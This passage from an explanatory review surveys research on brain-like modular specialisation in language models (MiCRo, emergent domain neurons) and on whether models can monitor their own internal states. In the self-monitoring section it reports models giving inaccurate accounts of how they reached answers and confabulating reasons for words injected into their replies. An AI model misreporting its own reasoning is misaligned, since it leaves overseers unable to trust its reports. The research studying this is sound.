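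| Social | Theory-of-mind network | Works out what other people think and feel |
| World | Default mode network | Is active in remembering, imagining and following long stories |

The researchers began with small pretrained language models, mainly two from Meta's Llama 3.2 series with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of every layer, including its attention stage, and added a router that sends each token to one of the copies. The four experts were identical at first, so the researchers used three stages of further training to make them specialize.

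In the first stage they trained only the experts, on 3,055 worked examples. About a third were mathematics, logic and physics problems, a third concerned irony, emotions and other people's beliefs, and a third covered everyday and scientific knowledge. Most of the worked answers came from OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o labelled each phrase in the answers with one of the four networks, and only the matching expert trained on that phrase. The language expert had no problem set of its own, so it learned from phrases in the other experts' sets.

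In the second stage, the researchers froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. In the third, they trained the whole model on about 939,000 general examples of instructions and responses, with no labels and no constraint to keep the experts in their roles. The experts still kept their roles, and throughout this stage the smaller Llama model's router kept sending each kind of question to much the same experts.

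A little guidance at the start can evidently have a lasting effect, but this depends on how the model is divided. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the standard design, in which experts share one attention stage, the intended roles appeared in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but not in the 3-billion one or in a different model with 1.7 billion parameters. Copying whole layers solved the problem at these sizes but required storing almost four times as many parameters.

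### Testing whether the experts have the intended roles

The trained router mostly routed text as its designers had hoped. It sent arithmetic to the logic expert, and it sent the social expert questions such as why Sarah looked away when John asked if she was okay. In the early layers it used the language expert for every subject, and it used the other experts only in deeper layers. The researchers compare this with the brain, where the language network handles nearly all verbal input before other networks take over.

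The router's choices also partly matched human judgements that were not used in its training. People had rated 1,000 six-word sentences for qualities such as how much they concerned mental states. The router gave the social expert more weight as that rating rose, and gave the world expert more weight as ratings for physical objects and places rose.

AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled the experts one at a time to test whether they affected the model's answers. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the language expert made the model worse at almost everything. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several. Removing the social expert left the model's replies to a personal problem coherent but cold.

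These results are good evidence that the experts do different jobs. They are less surprising than similar results would be in an undivided network, because the first stage of training assigned the experts these jobs.

The localiser tests are more independent. Neuroscientists find a person's language network by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences and while they read strings of nonsense words. Researchers can make the same comparison in a language model by looking for the units whose responses differ most between the two. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the most selective 10% of units for each of three such tests. The language test mostly picked out units in the language expert. A test for the multiple-demand network, which compares hard problems with easy ones, picked out the logic expert.

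Two of the three tests support the comparison with the brain, but the third, for social reasoning, was inconclusive. In an early version of the work, AlKhamissi and colleagues reported that this test did not find the social expert. In the later version, it found some units there, and more of them in the larger model. They suggest that a model may need some social ability before a test can locate it. The test may also be too small, since it has only ten pairs of examples, compared with 240 for language and 100 for the multiple-demand network.

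### Does the division improve performance?

AlKhamissi and colleagues trained two comparison models on the same total amount of data to separate the effect of having experts from the effect of giving them these particular roles. One model was undivided, and the other had four experts per layer but no assigned roles.

The October 2025 revision of the paper gives results on eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The table shows the simple average of the eight scores.

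| Base model | Undivided | Experts without roles | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 31.6% | 31.7% | 30.7% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 38.5% | 39.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 41.5% | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 53.4% | 51.1% | 52.2% |

With both Llama models, the undivided version beat MiCRo on seven of the eight tests. Many of those differences are within the margin of error, but some are not. With the 3-billion-parameter model, for example, MiCRo scored 45.4% on MMLU and the undivided version scored 48.6%. The undivided version also stores far fewer parameters, because it has one copy of each layer instead of four.

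The brain-inspired roles helped the Llama models that had experts. At both sizes, MiCRo averaged more than a point higher than the version without roles, and it led by four to six points on a set of school mathematics problems. But the roles recovered only part of the performance lost by dividing the network, probably because each copy of a layer trains on just a fraction of the text.

Other training methods narrowed or reversed the gap. After further training on human preferences, MiCRo averaged 26.8% on four reasoning tests and the undivided Llama model 25.4%. With medical training data in the third stage, MiCRo averaged 42.2% on medical tests and the Llama model 41.9%. AlKhamissi and colleagues are therefore rather generous when they write in the abstract of the 2026 version that MiCRo "outperforms or matches comparable baselines". In most of these comparisons MiCRo performs about as well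 as an undivided model, and its clearer advantage is that people can identify its parts and switch them off.

### CogBench and human behaviour

Test scores measure ability, so AlKhamissi and colleagues used CogBench to assess the second sense of "human-like", a human pattern of behaviour. CogBench, introduced by Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues in 2024, presents seven classic psychology experiments as text and derives ten measures from a model's choices. These include how willing the model is to take risks, how much it prefers a reward now to a larger one later, how it explores unfamiliar options, and how quickly it learns.

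The researchers rescaled each measure so that random choices score 0 and the human average scores 1. They then combined the ten measures into one similarity score:

S = 1 − (1/n) Σ |s<sub>i</sub> − 1| / max(1, s<sub>i</sub>)

Here n is the number of measures and s<sub>i</sub> is the model's rescaled score on one of them. A model that scores 1 on everything gets a similarity of 1. Scoring 0.5 on a measure lowers the similarity as much as scoring 2, because both give an error of 0.5. This suits a test of likeness, since a model that learns twice as fast as people isn't behaving like them.

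MiCRo had a higher average similarity than both comparison models when built on either Llama model, and did about as well as them when built on the two smaller base models. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the results as competitive overall, with a clear lead only for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

This is better evidence that the model is human-like than the reasoning scores are, but it is fairly limited. A model can match people's average tendency to take risks without making the same choices as a person on the same occasions. CogBench originally let models write their answers, but the researchers took whichever option the model rated most probable, so their scores may not be comparable with other published ones. Only one of the ten measures, metacognition, concerns how well a model judges its own performance, the ability most relevant to the case for higher modules.

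### Does the router regulate the experts?

The router is the closest thing in MiCRo to a higher module. It takes a representation from earlier layers and selects which expert runs next. But it makes this selection before the expert runs, and it receives no information about how well the expert did. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is control with hardly any monitoring.

Monitoring could occur through the next layer's router, which receives a representation that the last expert has changed, so signs of a mistake might lead it to choose a different expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't test for this, and one of their results suggests that any such correction is weak. Disabling the social expert slightly improved mathematics scores, so the router had apparently been sending some tokens to an expert that made the answers worse, and a person had to notice this and switch that expert off.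 On the broader tests, the researchers report the gains from removing the best expert to remove, chosen after seeing the scores. Those gains show what a good regulator might achieve, but not that the model has one.

The comparison with the brain also leaves out control, the function that advocates of higher modules care about most. The multiple-demand network includes areas of the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, which Miller and Cohen, and Botvinick and colleagues, linked to control. In MiCRo, its counterpart is one of four equal experts. It can solve an equation, but it can't control the other three experts or make any of them rerun.

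Another limit is that nobody has shown the method to work beyond 3 billion parameters, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. The standard design failed in their larger models. This is a reason for caution, since large commercial models use that design, which needs less compute.

### Matching experts to brain activity

The localiser tests compare parts of MiCRo with brain networks only indirectly. AlKhamissi and colleagues wanted to compare these parts with recordings of brain activity, but found few suitable recordings outside the language network. In September 2026 another team made this kind of comparison with different models.

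In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six experts, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, logical, social and abstract thinking. Each expert is a complete version of an ordinary language model with 8 or 14 billion parameters, not part of a mixture, and no router connects them. The researchers made some experts by fine-tuning the model on text about one domain, and others by instructing it to concentrate on one.

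They used brain scans of 62 people who had listened to stories or read short passages. For each expert, they fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal state as it processes the same words, then tested the formula on new text. In the regions that earlier studies associate with social thinking, for example, the social expert should predict activity better than the other five do. The main measure was

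displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching expert

where rank 1 is the best of six and 3.5 is the average expected by chance. (One set of scans had only five regions, so there the chance rank was 3.)

Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and set of scans, and statistically significant in 12. In the most striking case it was 1.56, meaning the matching expert ranked about second on average, but that result came from only three people. Across all 62 people, displacement ranged from 0.17 to 0.49, so the matching expert typically ranked around third, slightly better than chance.

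The controls make the result more convincing. Sourati and colleagues also made "experts" in zebra stripes and typewriter restoration, and trained others on pirate English. Training on pirate English and similar changes of style changed the model nearly four times as much as the cognitive training did, but the changes didn't match the expected brain regions. A list of words from a domain usually worked less well than an instruction to think about that domain, although for one of the three models the list worked as well or better on the stories.

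Specialising a model hardly changed how well it predicted activity across the whole brain. In the largest group of participants, accuracy rose by 0.1% with instructions and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither change was significant. An expert does predict its own region a little better relative to the others.

Instructions worked about as well as fine-tuning, which is the finding hardest to reconcile with the claim that designers have to build in brain-like divisions. An instruction changes no weights, so a single network that nobody had divided already contained whatever brought it closer to the social or spatial regions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such networks develop specialised parts on their own.

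## Specialised parts that form inside ordinary language models

MiCRo's designers decided in advance what each of its brain-like experts would do, whereas an ordinary language model's internal organisation develops during training. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea de Varda of MIT asked whether training alone produces the division of labour that neuroscientists find in the brain.

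Some features of the brain look like accidents of evolution. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere, for example, but those who use the right seem no worse at it. The division into networks for language and for different kinds of reasoning hardly varies from person to person, so it may matter more. It may also save energy, because a brain uses less when fewer neurons are active for each task. But a feedforward pass in a language model uses the same energy however many neurons are active. If the same division forms in language models, saving energy can't be the only reason for it.

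### Tracing an answer to its neurons

Han, Andreas and colleagues used 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tested language (mostly grammar), twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, but for many of the tasks nobody has confirmed with brain scans that people use that network.

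Every problem was a pair of prompts that differed in one detail and therefore had different answers. In arithmetic, "132 - 129 =" became "130 - 129 =". In a social task, Ali had either won or lost a competition, and the model had to say how he felt. In a physical task, a torch shone on rough charcoal or on a steel blade, and the model had to say whether the surface absorbed or reflected the light. The researchers used only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly, and dropped a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of pairs.

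The direct way to find out whether a neuron matters is to run the model on one prompt, give that neuron the activation it had on the other prompt, and see how far the answer shifts. But the smallest of the models has 1.3 million neurons of the kind the researchers examined, so this would take 1.3 million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward runs and one backward calculation of the kind used in training. Each neuron's score is

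attribution = (z<sub>original</sub> − z<sub>alternative</sub>) × ∂m/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activation on each prompt, and m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the wrong one. The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which m changes as z increases.

The prompt "The keys on the table" needs the verb "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference for "are", its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores 0 if it detects the plural but doesn't influence the verb, or if it influences the verb but has the same activation on both prompts. The method assumes this effect is linear, which is only approximately right.

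For each task, the researchers added up the scores over all the pairs and took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two tasks each have ten top neurons and share two of them, the sets contain 18 different neurons, so the overlap index is 2/18, or 11%. The index is lower than the 20% of each task's top neurons that the other task shares.

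### Four groups in six models

The six models came from four families and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. On average, the sets of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and by 3.0% when they came from different domains. This pattern held in each model. In the smallest model, where each set had 1,311 neurons, those averages would mean about 300 shared neurons within a domain and 76 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share one or two.

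The researchers also had a clustering program group the tasks by overlap alone. Its groups came close to the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. However, the researchers had set the number of groups at four in advance.

To check that the neurons affect behaviour, Han, Andreas and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activations with the values from the alternative prompt while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

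| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average loss within domains is high partly because formal reasoning has so many tasks that it supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the loss would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between losses within and across domains was not statistically significant. The intervention is also harsher than disabling neurons, because the replacement values push the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons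 to zero or to their average in one model, the losses were smaller but still greater within domains (1.5 to 8.5 points) than across them (at most 1.3 points).

In one example, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled its language neurons, the model got the physics right but in broken grammar. When they disabled its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. For this demonstration they disabled 5% of the neurons, fifty times the usual share.

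The specialised neurons for all four domains are most common in the same middle and late layers, instead of forming separate regions as they do in the brain. Only the language neurons are also common in the early layers. The models therefore resemble the brain mainly in which tasks share neurons, rather than in where those neurons are.

The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but got only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs right, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons showed the division between language and everything else, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. This is consistent with the finer division depending on being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models and was trained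 differently, so the comparison can't show that ability is the cause.

### How separate are the parts?

Shared vocabulary could explain why tasks in the same domain use overlapping neurons, since social problems mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials. The paired prompts remove part of this effect, because a neuron that responds equally to both versions scores zero. The researchers also grouped the tasks by similarity of wording, using four standard measures. The best of these reached an agreement of 0.39 with the four domains, compared with 0.78 for the neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for similar wording, though the effect was much weaker with the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences.

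These controls compared the prompts but not the answers. The arithmetic problems all have numbers as answers, and several of the language tasks end in a choice between a singular and a plural word. Some of the shared neurons may therefore help produce a type of answer and have little to do with the reasoning behind it.

The choice of threshold matters more. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. With the top 1%, it was about twice the overlap across domains, and with the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Specialisation is strongest among a small number of very influential neurons, and most of the others that contribute to a task are much less specific to its domain. In one model, interfering with the top 5% lowered scores by 43 points within domains and almost 17 points across them.

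Even among the top 0.1% of neurons, two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter. A domain is therefore more like a group of overlapping sets of neurons than a single part that handles all its tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, had found something similar in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They started from a distinction in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) between getting the form of language right, which the brain's language network handles in people, and using language to reason or recall facts.

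For each of ten main tasks, Hanna and colleagues looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 85% of the model's performance when the rest of the network receives activations from a misleading prompt. This test is stricter than disabling neurons because the circuit must be sufficient for the task as well as necessary. The circuits for linguistic form had a median overlap of 15% with one another and 11% with the circuits for reasoning and recall, so the models had no single language circuit. These figures are close to those Han, Andreas and colleagues got with their broadest threshold, which suggests the two results conflict less than they seem to.

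Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one task of linguistic form typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another such task, and a circuit for one reasoning or recall task recovered 14% on another. When circuits of one kind were run on tasks of the other kind, the figures were only 1% and 5%. All of these figures are low, but they suggest that similar tasks share the connections that matter most, even when their circuits overlap little overall.

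The language group may also be narrower than its name suggests. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested 67 points of English grammar in seven models. Agreement rules, such as the one that makes "the keys are" right and "the keys is" wrong, drew on many of the same units, but most other kinds of grammar did not. Five of the eight language tasks in the study of 46 tasks test agreement, so the language neurons it found may be mostly agreement neurons.

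That would help to explain why, in the table, disabling the language neurons hardly affected reasoning, even though the model received every task as text. The researchers scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, where a model has to choose between "stand" and "stands". They would mostly have missed neurons that had helped the model to read the question earlier.

### Why earlier searches found less

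Researchers had looked for modules inside ordinary networks before, with mixed results. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained small networks, froze their weights, and searched for the fewest weights that could still do one chosen task. A network that had learned to add and multiply used partly separate weights for each operation. But when a network had to add two different pairs of inputs, it learned addition twice. Removing the weights that a recurrent network used for the first sum cut its accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left the second sum unaffected.

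A good modular design would use one adder for both sums. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks specialise readily but don't reuse what they have learned, and that sharing between two tasks depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are. Large language models may be better at reuse, because they use overlapping neurons for problems written in digits and in words.

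*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used the same localiser tests as the MiCRo study and disabled the 1% of units that the language test picked out most strongly. One model then continued "The quick brown fox" with little except repetitions of the word "fool". Disabling these units impaired language in all ten models tested. Similar tests for reasoning and social understanding found specialised units in only three and four models out of ten, respectively.

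Those models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the missing units might have appeared in larger ones. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 90 billion parameters and did no better. Disabling units chosen with an arithmetic test damaged social reasoning more than disabling units chosen with a social one. The method therefore probably explains the difference. A localiser finds units that respond strongly to a kind of problem, whereas attribution patching also accounts for whether they influence the answer.

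Hanna and colleagues doubt even the positive result for language. A few units in these models have activations up to 20 times as large as their neighbours', and disturbing them ruins performance on almost any task. A test for large differences in activity is likely to pick them out. But the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found responded much more to sentences than to equations or computer code, which is harder to explain if they were just unusually active.

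### Interference or separate texts?

Han, Andreas and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference, which could explain why it arises even if saving energy doesn't. To predict the next word near the end of a detective story, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, all at once. If the same neurons carried all of this, the signals might get mixed up. Similarly, during learning, a change to the weights that improves social reasoning could damage physical reasoning if both depend on the same neurons.

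This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure interference. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, that networks specialise where their training text is already separate. Chinese, English and computer code use mostly different tokens, so training on one changes weights that the others hardly use. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them changes many of the same weights.

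Their evidence comes from three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They looked for neurons with more than 60% of their activity in one of four domains. When the domains were groups of academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons qualified, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the network's activity more than 85% of the time. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, about 1% of neurons qualified. Disabling the 2% of neurons most specific to Chinese severely damaged prediction of Chinese text but barely affected prediction in the other three domains.

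The four cognitive domains are hard to explain this way, since most of the tasks are in English. But academic subjects don't correspond to kinds of thinking. History and biology questions, for example, both depend heavily on recalling facts, so even a network organised like the brain might use the same neurons for both. Both studies link code with mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues found that disabling the neurons specific to code lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random neurons did, and the MIT researchers found that code and mathematics share neurons. People also use the same brain network, the multiple-demand network, for code and mathematics.

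Both explanations could be true, because text that is easy to separate gives a network an easy way to avoid interference. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could train identical networks on texts that need different kinds of reasoning but use the same words. Brains and language models are also not fully independent cases, which limits what comparing them can reveal. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up some of the division of labour in human thought from it.

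### Division without supervision

The results count against the claim that designers have to build modules in. No one designed these six networks to process mathematics and emotions differently, but they developed the separation during training, as advocates of scale would expect. Brains and language models also develop a similar division, which suggests that it is useful. But disabling neurons shows only that a network depends on them, not that it benefits from keeping them separate. To test for a benefit, researchers would have to compare equally trained networks that differ in how specialised they are. MiCRo came close to such a comparison, and its imposed division brought no general improvement in performance.

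It is also uncertain whether these groups of neurons are modules in the full sense, because nobody measured how much information passes between them. In a transformer, the neurons in each layer add their output to a common stream that all later layers can read, so the groups could be exchanging a lot of information.

The evidence that intelligent systems tend to divide their work gives some support to the case for higher modules, but the parts found so far work side by side. The group for formal reasoning is the most likely candidate for a supervisor, because its counterpart in the brain, the multiple-demand network, also supports attention and cognitive control. However, interfering with that group lowered performance outside its own domain by only 3 points, and social and physical reasoning should have suffered much more if the group regulated the others.

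This is at most weak evidence that language models have no supervising part. In all 46 tasks the model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and none required it to notice a mistake and try again, so a supervising part would have had almost nothing to do. Testing whether one network can monitor its own internal states needs a different kind of experiment.

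## Self-monitoring: can one network read and regulate its own states?

Asking a language model what is going on inside it is a poor way to find out. Its training text contains many human descriptions of thinking, so it can produce a convincing one whether or not it is true. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum at about 92, which helped the model reach the right answer. But when they asked how it had done the sum, it described steps it had not used, as Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*.

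The argument for higher modules assumes that the part of a system that does the work cannot also monitor and adjust itself well enough. A single network that did the work and reliably monitored and adjusted itself would count heavily against that argument. To test whether a network can do this, researchers need to know its internal states independently of the model's reports about them. They can either insert a state themselves or measure the states already there.

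### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took the first approach. He works at Anthropic, and first published the experiments in 2025. To find the pattern of activity that stands for "bread", he gave a Claude model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to answer. He did the same with many other words and subtracted their average, which removed whatever the requests had in common. Then he added the result to the model's activations during a different conversation:

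v = a<sub>bread</sub> − (average of a over other words)

h ← h + αv

Here a is the recorded list of activations, h is the list at the same layer during the test, and α is the strength of the injection.

In the test conversation, Lindsey told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" If it did, it had to name the thought's subject. The text was the same whether or not he injected a thought, so the model couldn't work out the answer from the text.

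Another model judged the responses. To count as a hit, a response had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept. Otherwise the tested model might start writing about bread because of the injection, then infer the injection from its own output. A false alarm was a claim to detect a thought when Lindsey had injected none.

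Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored hits on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. They gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, and lucky guessing can't explain the hits. In one miss, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections made the model ramble about the concept or write nonsense. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection.

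An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and the injections did not make it say yes more often. Smaller models do have this problem. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more likely to say yes, by almost the same amount for questions about its own state as for plain factual ones.

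In another experiment, the model could use self-monitoring to judge whether it had intended a reply. Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for saying it. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer evidently depended on a trace of what it had been about to say. This effect was strongest at a different layer from the effect in the first experiment, which suggests several narrow mechanisms and no central monitor.

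### Control on instruction

Lindsey also asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for aquariums. In every model, the match was stronger when the model was told to think about them. Promising a reward for thinking about them worked about as well, whereas a remark such as "I don't often think about aquariums" had the same or nearly the same effect as its opposite. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded before the last layer, so the model could represent the concept without it affecting the words.

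This is a limited kind of control. A person set the target, and the model didn't need to check how strongly it was representing aquariums to follow the instruction. Lindsey suspects that this control relies on the same mechanisms the model uses to follow an ordinary request to write about a topic, and doubts that it requires introspection.

### Learning from labelled examples

Ji-An and colleagues measured activity already present in the model. Their method comes from neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to change that activity. For language models, the conversation contains up to 256 sentences, each labeled 0 or 1. To assign the labels, the researchers averaged the model's activations over each sentence, measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction, and split the results into two groups.

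Some of the directions had an obvious meaning. The sentences described moral and immoral acts, and one direction best separated the two. Others were principal components, which are ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The first captures the most variation, and the 512th very little.

The models had three tasks. In the first, they had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the second, they had to write a sentence that would produce a given label. In the third, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations towards the label anyway. They measured control by comparing the two instructions:

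d = (m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>) / s

Here m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>0</sub> are the average positions along the direction when the model aims for label 1 and label 0, and s is the typical spread around those averages. A d of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

Prediction improved with more examples and was best for the moral direction. It was worse for the principal components, especially the later ones, and always fell well short of what the activations would have allowed. Control followed the same order and was weakest for the late components (the 32nd, 128th and 512th). Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control only a small "metacognitive space" within their activity. Control was imprecise even within that space, as a prompt aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other components did.

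Control was also much weaker when the model couldn't choose its own words. Most of the effect in the second task therefore came from writing a suitable sentence, which changes the activations just as reading one would.

### What an outsider could have guessed

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) made the most thorough criticism of both sets of experiments. They set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must draw on internal states in a way that the text alone could not support, which they call privileged access, and the model must represent something *about* its own states. They point out that every computation in a network uses internal states, yet nobody thinks a model introspects whenever it judges that a film review is favourable.

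They argued that the neurofeedback task fails the first condition. A model can label a kind act 1 because earlier sentences labelled 1 also described kind acts, without reading its own activations. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before they looked for the direction that best separated them. The resulting direction was still a real feature of the model's activity, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy in predicting labels fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

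For the principal components, a simple classifier trained on the input words, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model's own predictions. The labels could therefore be inferred from the sentences alone.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Singh and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness. After reading evidence that the capital of France is Rome, for example, a model had to report how strongly it internally represented that belief and its earlier belief that the capital is Paris, choosing from three levels. Two models were right 42% to 54% of the time, while a classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% to 57% of the time. This shows that a shortcut existed, but not that the models used it, because the classifier could train on up to 450 examples and the models were given only 30.

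A model that fails the shuffled-label test, which uses a meaningless direction, may still have some access to meaningful ones, since people can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons either. But the failure does mean that the original result is no longer evidence of such access.

Later experiments on control support the same conclusion. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could raise a score computed from their own activations. The models repeated one sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise the score, without being told what it measured. The feedback had a statistically significant effect in the right direction in 45 of 120 settings, but every effect was small (d below 0.5), and most of the significant results came from one model and one set of sentences.

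Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, compared a model's ability to move its own score with another model's ability to move that score. When a model could write its own sentences, it sometimes moved its score a long way, but another model of similar skill moved it just as far. With the sentence fixed, three of ten models still showed a small, consistent effect of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can adjust its own activity in response to feedback.

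### Injected thoughts or general oddness?

Lindsey's test meets the condition of privileged access, because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues objected that it can't distinguish "something was injected" from "something is unusual", since the two were true on exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

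Singh and colleagues used open models because researchers outside Anthropic cannot access the Claude models' activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some hits and very few false alarms, but both also tended to describe the obsession prompt as an injected thought. When given a third possible answer, that somebody had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this three-way test.

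This refutes the claim that these models recognise tampering as such, but it matters less for the dispute about higher modules. A student who senses that a calculation has gone wrong, but not why, is still monitoring it, and Nelson and Narens's scheme requires only that information about the lower level reaches the upper one. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not know where a disturbance came from. They worry that a crude alarm, which goes off whenever activity is unusually strong, could give the same answers without representing anything about the network's states. Such an alarm is still enough for many kinds of regulation.

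Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replied along these lines in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They argued that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely put it into words. They also designed a harder task, in which the model saw ten labelled words and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and only the first token of its answer counted.

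| Model | Right position after an injection | Right when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. A general tendency to say yes can't explain these results, because the model had to pick a position. Simply detecting strong activity can't explain them either, because random patterns of the same size left accuracy below chance. However, Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and the scores depended heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama reported a position on 87% of the trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues also didn't repeat the obsession test, so Singh and colleagues' point about the source of a disturbance still applies.

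### The mechanism behind detection

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from other tokens. The first group, about 3% to 4% of the heads, is in the middle layers and influences whether the model reports a change at all. The second group, one or two heads in a later layer, helps select the position. In one test, they took the first group's output from a run with an injection at one word and the second group's output from a run with an injection at a different word. The answer matched the second group's word on 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's on 3% to 5%.

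*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, studied his original task in Gemma 3 27B. Soon after the injection layer, a very large number of features each respond weakly to a disturbance in a particular direction. Together they suppress a later group of "gate" features, which normally favour the answer "no". Restoring the gates to their undisturbed values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended mostly on other, later parts of the network, so noticing a disturbance and identifying it are largely separate.

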